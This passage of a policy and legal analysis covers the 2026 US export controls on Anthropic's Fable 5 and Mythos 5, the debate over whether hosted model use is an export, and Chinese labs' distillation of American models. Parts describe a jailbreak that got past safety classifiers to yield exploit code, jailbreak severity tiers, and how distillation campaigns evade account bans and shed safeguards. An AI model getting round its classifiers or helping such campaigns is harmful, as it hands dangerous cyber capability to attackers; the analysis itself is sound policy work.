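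The government's concern makes sense because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, and only the safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release widely. If the safeguards failed, a foreign intelligence service could use those abilities through an ordinary account. Administration officials also said that Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously, Axios reported. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for damaging the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

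Anthropic called the flaw narrow. In its first statement, it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any faults. It had seen the technique find a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. At the end of June, it published a comparison showing that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

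As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which makes them less likely to miss a harmful one. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer some of these borderline requests. A more serious one produces a particular kind of harmful help, and a "universal" jailbreak opens up a whole class of it. Anthropic said Amazon's technique was only a minor jailbreak and that nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5.

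The comparison is good evidence that the reported output gave an attacker little new. If a Chinese model can do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from China's intelligence services doesn't prevent them from doing it. But Anthropic chose and ran the tests itself, and the tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had reported, so they can't show how far a determined attacker could have taken the technique. Anthropic's later account was also less reassuring than its first statement, which had not mentioned the exploit code. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, described a more alarming flaw that gave access to the model's ability to find previously unknown vulnerabilities and write working attacks.

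Independent experts mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reported that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The center has not been free to publish its own view because administration officials told it in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

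The two sides also had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic is working on the proposal with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A government could use such a scale to decide when to act, but it would have reason to be wary of one written by the companies it applies to.

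### The suspicion of a political motive

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government then put the company on a national security blacklist, which Reuters described as retaliation. When Commerce acted against Anthropic a few months later, some critics suspected that the department was motivated by that dispute. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the administration's record left little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. But the think tank conceded that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

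Officials gave only security reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm the report about Amazon's chief executive when a House committee questioned him in July. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reported.

Several facts suggest that the government was not simply pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. The warning came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and works with it on Glasswing. Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks, and the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to hold back a model. But Commerce published none of its evidence, and there is no public sign that any other developer received such a letter, even though Anthropic said that rival models could do what had caused the alarm. The complaint about recklessness fits either explanation.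 A dismissive reply is a good reason to doubt that a company will fix a flaw, but officials already in conflict with a company may be quicker to see its reply as dismissive.

Four House members from both parties questioned Lutnick on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to pause or fix the model before ordering it to stop. They also asked who would decide when access could resume, and on what criteria.

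### Why a ban on foreign users shut out everyone

Anthropic cut off Americans, though Commerce had not required it to, because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its payment and connection records did not show who counted as a foreign person under export law.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off Americans travelling abroad while leaving access open to foreign students and workers in the United States, and to anyone abroad using a VPN with an American address. Asking for identity documents would have worked better, but an ordinary driving licence doesn't prove citizenship, and the company would have had to check a huge number of people on a Friday evening.

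Even a good check makes many mistakes at that scale. Suppose a service has 60 million users who are foreign persons, and its check wrongly passes one in a thousand of them. It would admit 60,000 people whom the order excludes, and each could be a violation.

Users who get access through a business are even harder to check. A bank may buy access for 10,000 employees, and the developer sees only the bank's account. Another customer may build the model into its own product and serve people unknown to the developer. Anthropic also sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which deal directly with their own customers. To obey the order without a shutdown, every company in such a chain would have needed to check its users and pass on the results.

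The order applied inside Anthropic too, so its foreign employees needed a licence to work on models that the government wanted the company to fix. BIS's January 2025 rule had avoided both problems.

The June 26 letter avoided the nationality problem by naming organisations. Anthropic could easily tell whether an account belonged to a listed organisation, and the exemption covered that organisation's foreign employees, so nobody had to check users' nationalities. This works for a hundred institutions that use a specialised tool, but it would not work for a product that Anthropic described as serving hundreds of millions of people.

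In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) observed that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It certainly made the burden of the order obvious to American customers. But the company faced criminal penalties and had no tested way to separate its users, so a cautious lawyer would probably have advised a complete shutdown whatever the politics.

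Developers could prepare for another such letter by collecting proof of nationality in advance, which would let them keep serving Americans during a future dispute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls of this kind. Developers would have to gather sensitive documents from everyone, which raises the same privacy objection that critics made to the 2024 proposal for cloud customers. These controls would also make a ban on foreign users much easier for the government to impose.

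Foreign customers could do little to protect themselves. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for the European Union to secure its own supply of AI. That reaction worked against the administration's effort to persuade other countries to build on American technology.

### OpenAI's limited release

On June 26, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been planning a general launch. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities in advance, and that officials had asked it to start with a small group.

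Axios reported that the government had approved the participating companies, while OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also objected to making the practice permanent, saying this would keep the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

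The strongest of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had abilities similar to those that worried officials about Mythos. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with an earlier preview of Mythos on one test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. But Sol had not produced a complete, working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself, and OpenAI judged that it was below the company's most serious category of cyber risk.

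Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI faced no known licence requirement, and its existing products were unaffected. It had to wait about two weeks for the government to clear a wider release. The comparison suggests that developers do better to negotiate before a launch than after one, though early cooperation did not protect Anthropic. Anthropic had worked with the government before launching Fable 5, including through voluntary testing, and had its approval if Reuters's source was right. The government still imposed a licence requirement three days after the launch.

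### Kessler's testimony

Kessler defended the letter at a July hearing on his bureau's budget and confirmed that it had not gone through an interagency review. His position that such letters do not need that review fits the military-intelligence provision. It is less convincing for the power over emerging technologies, because ECRA requires several departments to take part in identifying those technologies.

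Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Trump had described that path as voluntary. Kessler did not say that refusing to join would itself be grounds for a letter, and legally it should not be, since BIS would still need to find a risk that its rules cover. But a company deciding whether to join could reasonably take his answer as a warning.

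Kessler expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models. But he told Keith Self, a Texas Republican, that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the voluntary framework had been completed by its deadline. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials discussed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). According to three people familiar with the discussions,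 cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies that take part will receive the details.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry American officials most. Those reasons don't justify hiding the procedure, including how long a review takes, who makes the decision and whether a developer can challenge it.

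Secrecy also favours companies already in the review process. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of their preview, and that groups on the left and right wanted the framework published. A new company could spend months building a model without knowing whether the government would want to review it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing a model with foreign governments. The second point matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

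The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued BIS and three other defendants for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). In September the government handed over 132 pages, which disclosed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides also reached an agreement that month. Around the start of November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

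### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. In his view, it sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when the public can have a model. He cites the events of June, when Commerce forced one developer to withdraw its models and, two weeks later, a competitor agreed to delay its own. He worries that presidents could secretly favour companies they had invested in, or give one political party early access before an election.

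In the order, the administration calls the framework voluntary and disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement. A developer can decline to take part without breaking the law. BGR, in an analysis published before the letter to Anthropic, saw the order as a workable starting point that imposed no new mandatory rules.

The administration is right about the order, but Conner's description fits how the government has behaved. An export control should in principle leave a developer free to serve Americans. But providers cannot reliably tell Americans from foreigners, so a letter that bars foreign users can also take a model off the US market. BIS can therefore stop a domestic release even though it has no power to license one, and Kessler has told developers that it may use such tools. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve"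 Fable 5.

The evidence so far comes from two companies in one summer, and the government restored or cleared both companies' models within weeks. That is too little evidence to show that officials would block a developer that refused to cooperate but had no known security flaw. The arrangement is also worse for developers than ordinary export licensing in one respect. Under ordinary licensing, an applicant can look up the rules, expect a decision within a set period and appeal a refusal. Developers outside the framework cannot find out whether it offers anything similar.

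Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic took a similar position on the day of the shutdown, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have published either the framework or a general rule on releasing models.

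## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Lutnick's letter of June 12, in the wording News Times printed, used the ordinary export terms "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" and included deemed exports. None of these terms obviously describes someone typing a question into a chat window.

Commerce seems to have meant its letter to cover people who only use the model over the internet. On June 26 it exempted more than 100 organisations, which presumably planned to use Mythos 5 that way and never to hold its weights. They would have needed an exemption only if that use could be an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of the export laws. But if a developer exports nothing when it answers a foreign user, the letter restricted little beyond the weights, and Anthropic had no legal duty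 to cut off its customers.

### The two powers that Lutnick cited

Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technology but, on its plainest reading, only after an interagency process with a comment period. There is no public sign that officials put Mythos 5 or Fable 5 through that process. In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published on June 18, four House members asked Commerce on what basis it could bypass those steps.

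Under the text of ECRA that FindLaw prints, the Secretary must also consider, when he sets the level of control, which countries already face export restrictions, and who might use the technology and for what. There is little sign that he did so in a requirement that applies equally to a Canadian hospital and a Chinese army unit, although a court might accept that he considered these factors and gave them little weight. ECRA also says he need not require a licence when an American company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers. Fable 5 fits that description well, but the clause permits him to exempt such sales without obliging him to.

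The other power, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, applies when there is a risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two country groups that include Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

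The provision covers both users and uses. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A "military-intelligence end use" means developing, producing, operating or repairing listed military items that support such an organisation. Finding flaws in ordinary software does not clearly fit the end-use definition. Commerce would have a stronger case arguing that the GRU itself might get access to the model, which is enough under the end-user definition.

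Neither definition explains why the letter covered every foreign person. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that Commerce regularly sends is-informed letters about chip exports to China, but that those letters concern specific counterparties. The government can reply that the provision is about diversion, which may begin anywhere. A Russian officer can open an account through a server in Toronto, so a licence requirement for Russia alone would miss him. But he could just as easily use a server in Chicago or a stolen American account, and the letter left Americans free to use both models. The risk of diversion better justifies checking customers' identities than excluding people by nationality.

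BIS reviews applications under this provision with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic would have had to overcome that presumption even to serve a British bank.

Both powers apply only to exports, reexports and transfers. A court would probably defer to Commerce on how dangerous the models were, but whether answering a prompt is an export is a legal question that evidence of danger does not resolve.

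### Weights, answers and access

Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, particular dangerous answers, and any access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best because they are a file that someone can send abroad. Giving a copy to a foreign engineer in California would probably release technology, as the Harvard Law Review essay also concludes. BIS listed weights as technology in January 2025. A developer could object that weights are more like object code, since people can't read them and only a computer can use them. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, so on that view the engineer could have a copy without a licence as long as it stayed in the country.

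That listing, ECCN 4E091, was still formally in force in June 2026. The Harvard essay treats it as rescinded, but BIS had only stopped enforcing it. If Anthropic trained the two models with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Commerce could have resumed enforcing the control on their weights. This would have been a much milder measure, because the 2025 rule exempted permanent foreign employees and did not restrict hosted access.

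According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before applied the term "technology" to a whole AI model, as opposed to the weights or source code behind it. The EAR defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not say which item Fable 5 was necessary for. The definition mentions "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to 1996 or earlier, when BIS could not have meant systems like Fable 5.

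A model's answer can meet the definition more easily. If someone asks how to make a radar component and gets correct instructions, those instructions are information necessary to produce it, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests of this by the Law Reform Institute. The institute worked with an expert on the State Department's arms-export rules and put straightforward questions to models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the tests show that models will supply such material but not how useful it is. The tests also concerned military data, which the State Department controls, though the EAR define civilian technology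 in a similar way.

Commerce can justify closing every foreign account only under the broadest theory, that a developer exports a model simply by letting a foreigner use it. A control on dangerous answers would not justify closing every account, because most answers are harmless. But the broad theory is hard to reconcile with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, which requires that a foreign person actually learn or receive technology or source code, not just use the model.

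### A prompt from Ohio

Suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa in Columbus, Ohio, asks Fable 5 for a program and receives working source code. The model runs on a server in Virginia.

| What Commerce controls | What the user received | Was it a release? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No part of the file | No |
| Each answer | The source code of a new program | Yes, if the code is subject to the EAR |
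| Any access to the model | The ability to use it | Only if use by itself reveals the model's technology or source code |

The government has a stronger case in the second row than much of the debate suggests. The definition of a release covers source code as well as technology, so Commerce would not have to prove that the program is technology. A written exchange of source code with a foreign person counts as a release, and the deemed export would be to India.

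A deemed export does not always need a licence. The EAR would ordinarily let the user have the program without one if it sorts invoices, but might require one if it breaks into routers, because they restrict some tools for cyberattacks. Lutnick's letter would change the result for the invoice program only if an export "of" Fable 5 includes everything that Fable 5 writes. That would be a strange reading, since a company that needs a licence to export a printing press does not usually need one for every page it prints.

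If the same user moves to Toronto, the deemed-export rule no longer applies, and the question is whether anything left the United States. The program did, and sending it would count as an export even if it were object code, because the object-code exclusion applies only to deemed exports. The model stayed in Virginia, and under the reasoning in BIS's 2014 opinion on online software, the Canadian user has received a result but not the software that produced it.

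An export also requires an exporter, and *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that this should be the developer, at least when it also runs the service, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. The answer is less clear when another company builds the model into its own product. BIS decided in 2009 that a cloud provider was not the exporter of a customer's data, but a model developer has a weaker case for the same treatment because its own system produces the material.

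The user might get the router program through a jailbreak. Just Security notes that civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so being tricked would not automatically excuse the developer. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that when a hacker breaks into a database, the hacker causes the release, not the unwitting owner. A developer could compare a jailbreak to such a break-in, though the comparison is imperfect because a hacker copies an existing file, while a jailbroken model composes the program and the developer's server sends it. The comparison is also less persuasive if the developer knows about the jailbreak and keeps the service running, because BIS said that a database owner could be liable if it knew what would happen.

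### The case for the government

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export attorney Loveless gives the government's basic argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. By this reasoning, if a jailbreak lets a foreign intelligence service use Fable 5 to attack computers, it makes little difference to the victims that the weights stayed in Virginia.

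Commerce can then argue that if some answers are controlled technology, and neither Anthropic nor the government can reliably block them, the only way to prevent illegal exports is to require a licence for the whole service. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend the order on preventive grounds like these. That makes the order's legality depend partly on how well Anthropic's safeguards worked, which Anthropic and the government disputed.

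Distillation gives Commerce a different reason to treat access as a transfer, because a foreign laboratory that has distilled a model keeps some of the model's abilities even if the developer closes the laboratory's accounts. Anthropic has often warned about distillation, so it would be awkward for the company to dismiss the danger in court.

But the laboratory has trained a new model without seeing Anthropic's weights or source code. The user in Ohio, who sent one prompt, has not even acquired a copy of the model's abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering: a skilled programmer can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet giving a foreigner object code in the United States is not a deemed export. Distillation would be a good reason to limit very large volumes of questions, if BIS had the power to do so, but it does not show that an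 ordinary user receives the model.

The government can also argue that ECRA gives it wide discretion. Congress told the Secretary to establish "appropriate controls", knowing that he would have to apply them to technologies it could not foresee. A court might be reluctant to read such a law in a way that leaves a dangerous technology uncontrolled just because developers deliver it as a service. But Congress authorised those controls on "the export, reexport, or in-country transfer of technology". The Secretary has discretion over which technologies to control and how strictly, and it is much less clear that he can redefine what counts as an export.

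Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, interviewed Chris McGuire, who worked on AI at the State Department and White House. McGuire had not seen the letter but thought there were probably ways to cover remote use. He added that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export controls because it worried about the effect on American businesses.

### The case against

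Past statements by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are the main obstacle to treating use of a hosted model as an export. The bureau's cloud opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 have limited force because they were letters about particular companies' facts. The 2016 rule is a bigger obstacle because it amended definitions that everyone has to follow. When BIS published the rule, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology or software is not a release, since such access does not reveal anything. It also wrote that the EAR "do not control services as such", apart from help with certain weapons and work on items involved in a violation.

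These statements appear in the explanation that accompanied the rule, not in the regulation itself, and an agency can change its interpretation. But when three commenters asked BIS to state in the regulation that a foreigner must gain actual access, BIS refused because it considered the intent already clear. It would be hard for Commerce to argue now that the definition left the question open.

On this reasoning, opening an account for the user in Ohio releases nothing. Once the user sends a prompt, the access is real, but it reveals only the answer. The Harvard essay extends the point to a ban based on dangerous answers, because those answers did not yet exist when Commerce sent its letter, so access to them was also only potential.

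Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes a general mismatch between export rules, which assume that one party transfers an identifiable item to another, and hosted models, which are continuously available to anyone with an account. An exporter sending a machine to Germany can name the machine and the buyer in a licence application, but a developer cannot describe in advance what millions of users will ask for.

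The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exclusion for published software. That defence looks weak for the model itself, because Anthropic let millions of people use Fable 5 but never let them download it.

The exclusion is more useful for a model's answers, since many of them repeat public information. If the user in Ohio receives code that anyone can find on a public website, the EAR do not cover it. But a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and sending those instructions privately to one customer does not publish them.

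In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take this as a sign that existing law does not already do so. The bill is some evidence for that view, but a bill that has passed only one chamber cannot settle what an older statute means, and its supporters may have wanted only to remove doubt. Still, when BIS restricted rented computing in November 2026, it was careful to do so by requiring licences for the chips.

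These arguments leave Commerce with a reasonable claim over the weights and some answers, but a weak claim over all foreign use. To uphold that weaker claim, a court would have to accept either that using a model reveals the model, or that the risk of a few illegal answers justifies requiring a licence for every answer.

### The free-speech argument

Lawyers call the emergency-powers law's protection for "informational materials" the Berman Amendment. Congress meant it to cover books, films and news, and the Harvard essay traces it to First Amendment concerns about free access to information. Section 4817 repeats the protection, so one of the two powers in Lutnick's letter does not apply if a model or its answers count as informational materials.

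The argument for protection is stronger for a model's answers than it first appears. If a user asks Fable 5 to explain a treaty, the resulting text would plainly be protected in a book. However, the Treasury's sanctions rules protect only materials that already exist, and Fable 5 writes the explanation after the user asks for it. Model weights do exist beforehand, but they are harder to describe as something people read or watch. The argument is even weaker for code that breaks into a router, since the code's value lies in what it does to the router.

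Lutnick's other power, the military-intelligence provision, does not depend on section 4817, but using it might not avoid the problem because section 4813 of ECRA contains a similar bar.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington (case number 1:26-cv-02225). Legion had built its platform on Fable 5, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to strike down the order and planned to seek an injunction to block its enforcement.

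According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argues that the order exceeded both ECRA and the emergency-powers law, and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also makes the argument about informational materials. The claim that Commerce exceeded its powers is especially important because ECRA removes most ordinary judicial review of export controls, but courts have sometimes heard claims that an agency acted outside its statute even when Congress has barred ordinary review.

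Legion also has to show that the government caused its loss. The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, so the government could argue that Anthropic chose to shut down the whole service. Having employees in Canada helps Legion's case on this point, because the letter covered them directly.

A week after Legion sued, Lutnick announced in the statement quoted by Fox Business that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". This removed most of the dispute's practical urgency. The lawsuit continues until a judge dismisses it or Legion drops it, and no ruling, dismissal or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026. But the withdrawal gave the government a strong ground to seek dismissal, because federal courts decide only live disputes and an order against the letter would now change nothing for Legion.

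Legion has two replies. A defendant usually cannot end a case just by stopping the disputed conduct if it remains free to start again, and Lutnick expressly kept the option of reimposing the control. Courts also make an exception for short-lived measures that are likely to recur against the same party, and the control lasted 18 days, far too short for a full lawsuit. But Legion would have to persuade the judge that Commerce is reasonably likely to cut off its access again, and the settlement with Anthropic makes that harder. If the judge dismisses the case for this reason, the court will not decide whether using a hosted model is an export.

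### Other legal routes

The Treasury can regulate some services that BIS cannot, because the emergency-powers law does not require an export. Its sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. According to the Harvard essay, this authority is an even shakier basis for the June order. The Berman Amendment applies directly, and the Treasury has no equivalent of an is-informed letter. Executive Order 13873 had declared an emergency over foreign threats to information technology, but it was designed for imports from foreign adversaries, not exports to the whole world.

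Mayer Brown's proposal to use the temporary 0Y521 series would address much of the complaint that Commerce singled out one company. Every developer could read the entry, and the same requirement would apply to any competitor's model with the listed features. But listing a model only makes it a controlled item, and BIS would still have to show that a foreign user's prompt causes an export of it.

BIS could instead list a kind of answer, such as working attack code for previously unknown flaws. Sending such code to a foreign person would be an obvious release. But the developer would have to decide within seconds whether each answer met the description, whether someone had already published it, and where the user was a citizen. Just Security notes that an expert ordinarily needs hours to classify technical information. It recommends that officials focus on the most sensitive subjects, accept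 that safeguards will sometimes fail, and consider what foreign models can already do. For a developer's foreign staff, it recommends the plans that universities and defence companies already use, with logs of model use, staff screening and regular audits.

A new statute could cover hosted access directly. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for any system of licensing frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal in an essay shortly before the June letter arrived. He would let the government block a model that outside testers found to pose unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Such a law need not depend on the user's nationality. If a model is too dangerous to offer a Canadian hospital because its safeguards do not work, that is also a reason to keep it from American users, whom export controls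 do not cover.

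## Routes that licences hardly reach: distillation and open publication

A foreign laboratory that uses a hosted model receives only answers, but it can acquire some of the better model's abilities by training its own model on a very large number of them. It can also download weights that another developer has published. BIS can do little about either through licences, because the provider of a hosted model usually does not know that its customer is a competitor collecting training data, and the EAR do not apply to published weights.

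### How answers become training data

A laboratory that wants to distil a model writes a large set of tasks, sends them to the stronger "teacher" model, discards the poor answers and trains its own "student" model on the rest. During training, the student predicts the teacher's answer to each task one token at a time. The laboratory adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this quantity:

loss = − Σ log p(next token | the task and the answer so far)

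Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote. A token assigned a probability of 1 per cent adds 4.6 to the loss, while one assigned 90 per cent adds only 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to handle new tasks of the same kind much as the teacher would, for instance by planning a program before writing it.

The teacher model can also mark the student model's work, and the laboratory then trains the student to earn higher marks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests in which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used Anthropic's model, Claude, this way.

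The student model never receives the teacher's weights, source code or original training data. It learns mostly what the teacher's answers show, so a laboratory that collects programming answers should not expect much improvement in chemistry. The laboratory also has little reason to copy the teacher's safeguards, and Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep them.

Distillation does not replace the rest of training either. If each exchange yields 1,000 tokens of useful text, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. The student must already be a capable model, and training one takes a great many chips. Distilled answers are most useful late in training, when a fairly small number of good examples can change a model's behaviour a lot. They save the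 laboratory much of the research it would need to produce such examples itself.

### What American developers disclosed

According to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' abilities in coordinated campaigns. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it said three laboratories had used fraudulent accounts to get around this ban. In June it accused a fourth company, Alibaba, in a letter to US lawmakers. Its September report covered seven laboratories, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

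| Anthropic's disclosure | Laboratory | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the three February laboratories together |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Included above |
| June, covering April 22 to June 5 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| September, covering May to July | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

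The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so they cannot be added. The June figure works out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A provider that looked at accounts one by one would have had little reason to suspect them.

Anthropic said it looked for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical requests aimed at one narrow ability. It linked the February campaigns to particular laboratories "with high confidence" using internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its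 traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Outsiders cannot check this, because the records are private. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and has long campaigned for export controls. But some of the evidence comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American models (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

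In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader charges in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

Parts of the advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use. Anthropic's records support the main accusation, but these problems and the small number of exchanges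 DeepSeek had with Claude (150,000) are reasons to be cautious about the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development.

### How the accused replied

None of the three laboratories named in February had answered publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in September. The Chinese government gave the fullest reply, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, which it released on July 16. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the charges lacked any evidence or legal basis. It said many American companies distil Chinese models and called the accusations a double standard.

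The ministry argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. The dates for Kimi K3 allow a rough test. The September advisory says Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which was publicly available from June 9 to 12 and again from July 1. That left about 18 days before K3 came out. Nobody could train a leading model from scratch in that time, but a laboratory could add Fable 5's answers to the last stage of training. The ministry's argument therefore counts against the idea that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable 5, but much less against the claim that Moonshot used Fable 5 at all. If the advisory is right, Commerce's June order did not stop Moonshot from getting the data it wanted.

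In its September report, Anthropic also accused Chinese laboratories of passing their own users' data to Claude during distillation, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry again rejected the American charges about distillation.

Critics also object to the word "theft". Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique, and Anthropic agrees that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The disagreement is about distilling another company's model without permission. American providers' contracts forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they receive, but breaking that term does not violate the EAR.

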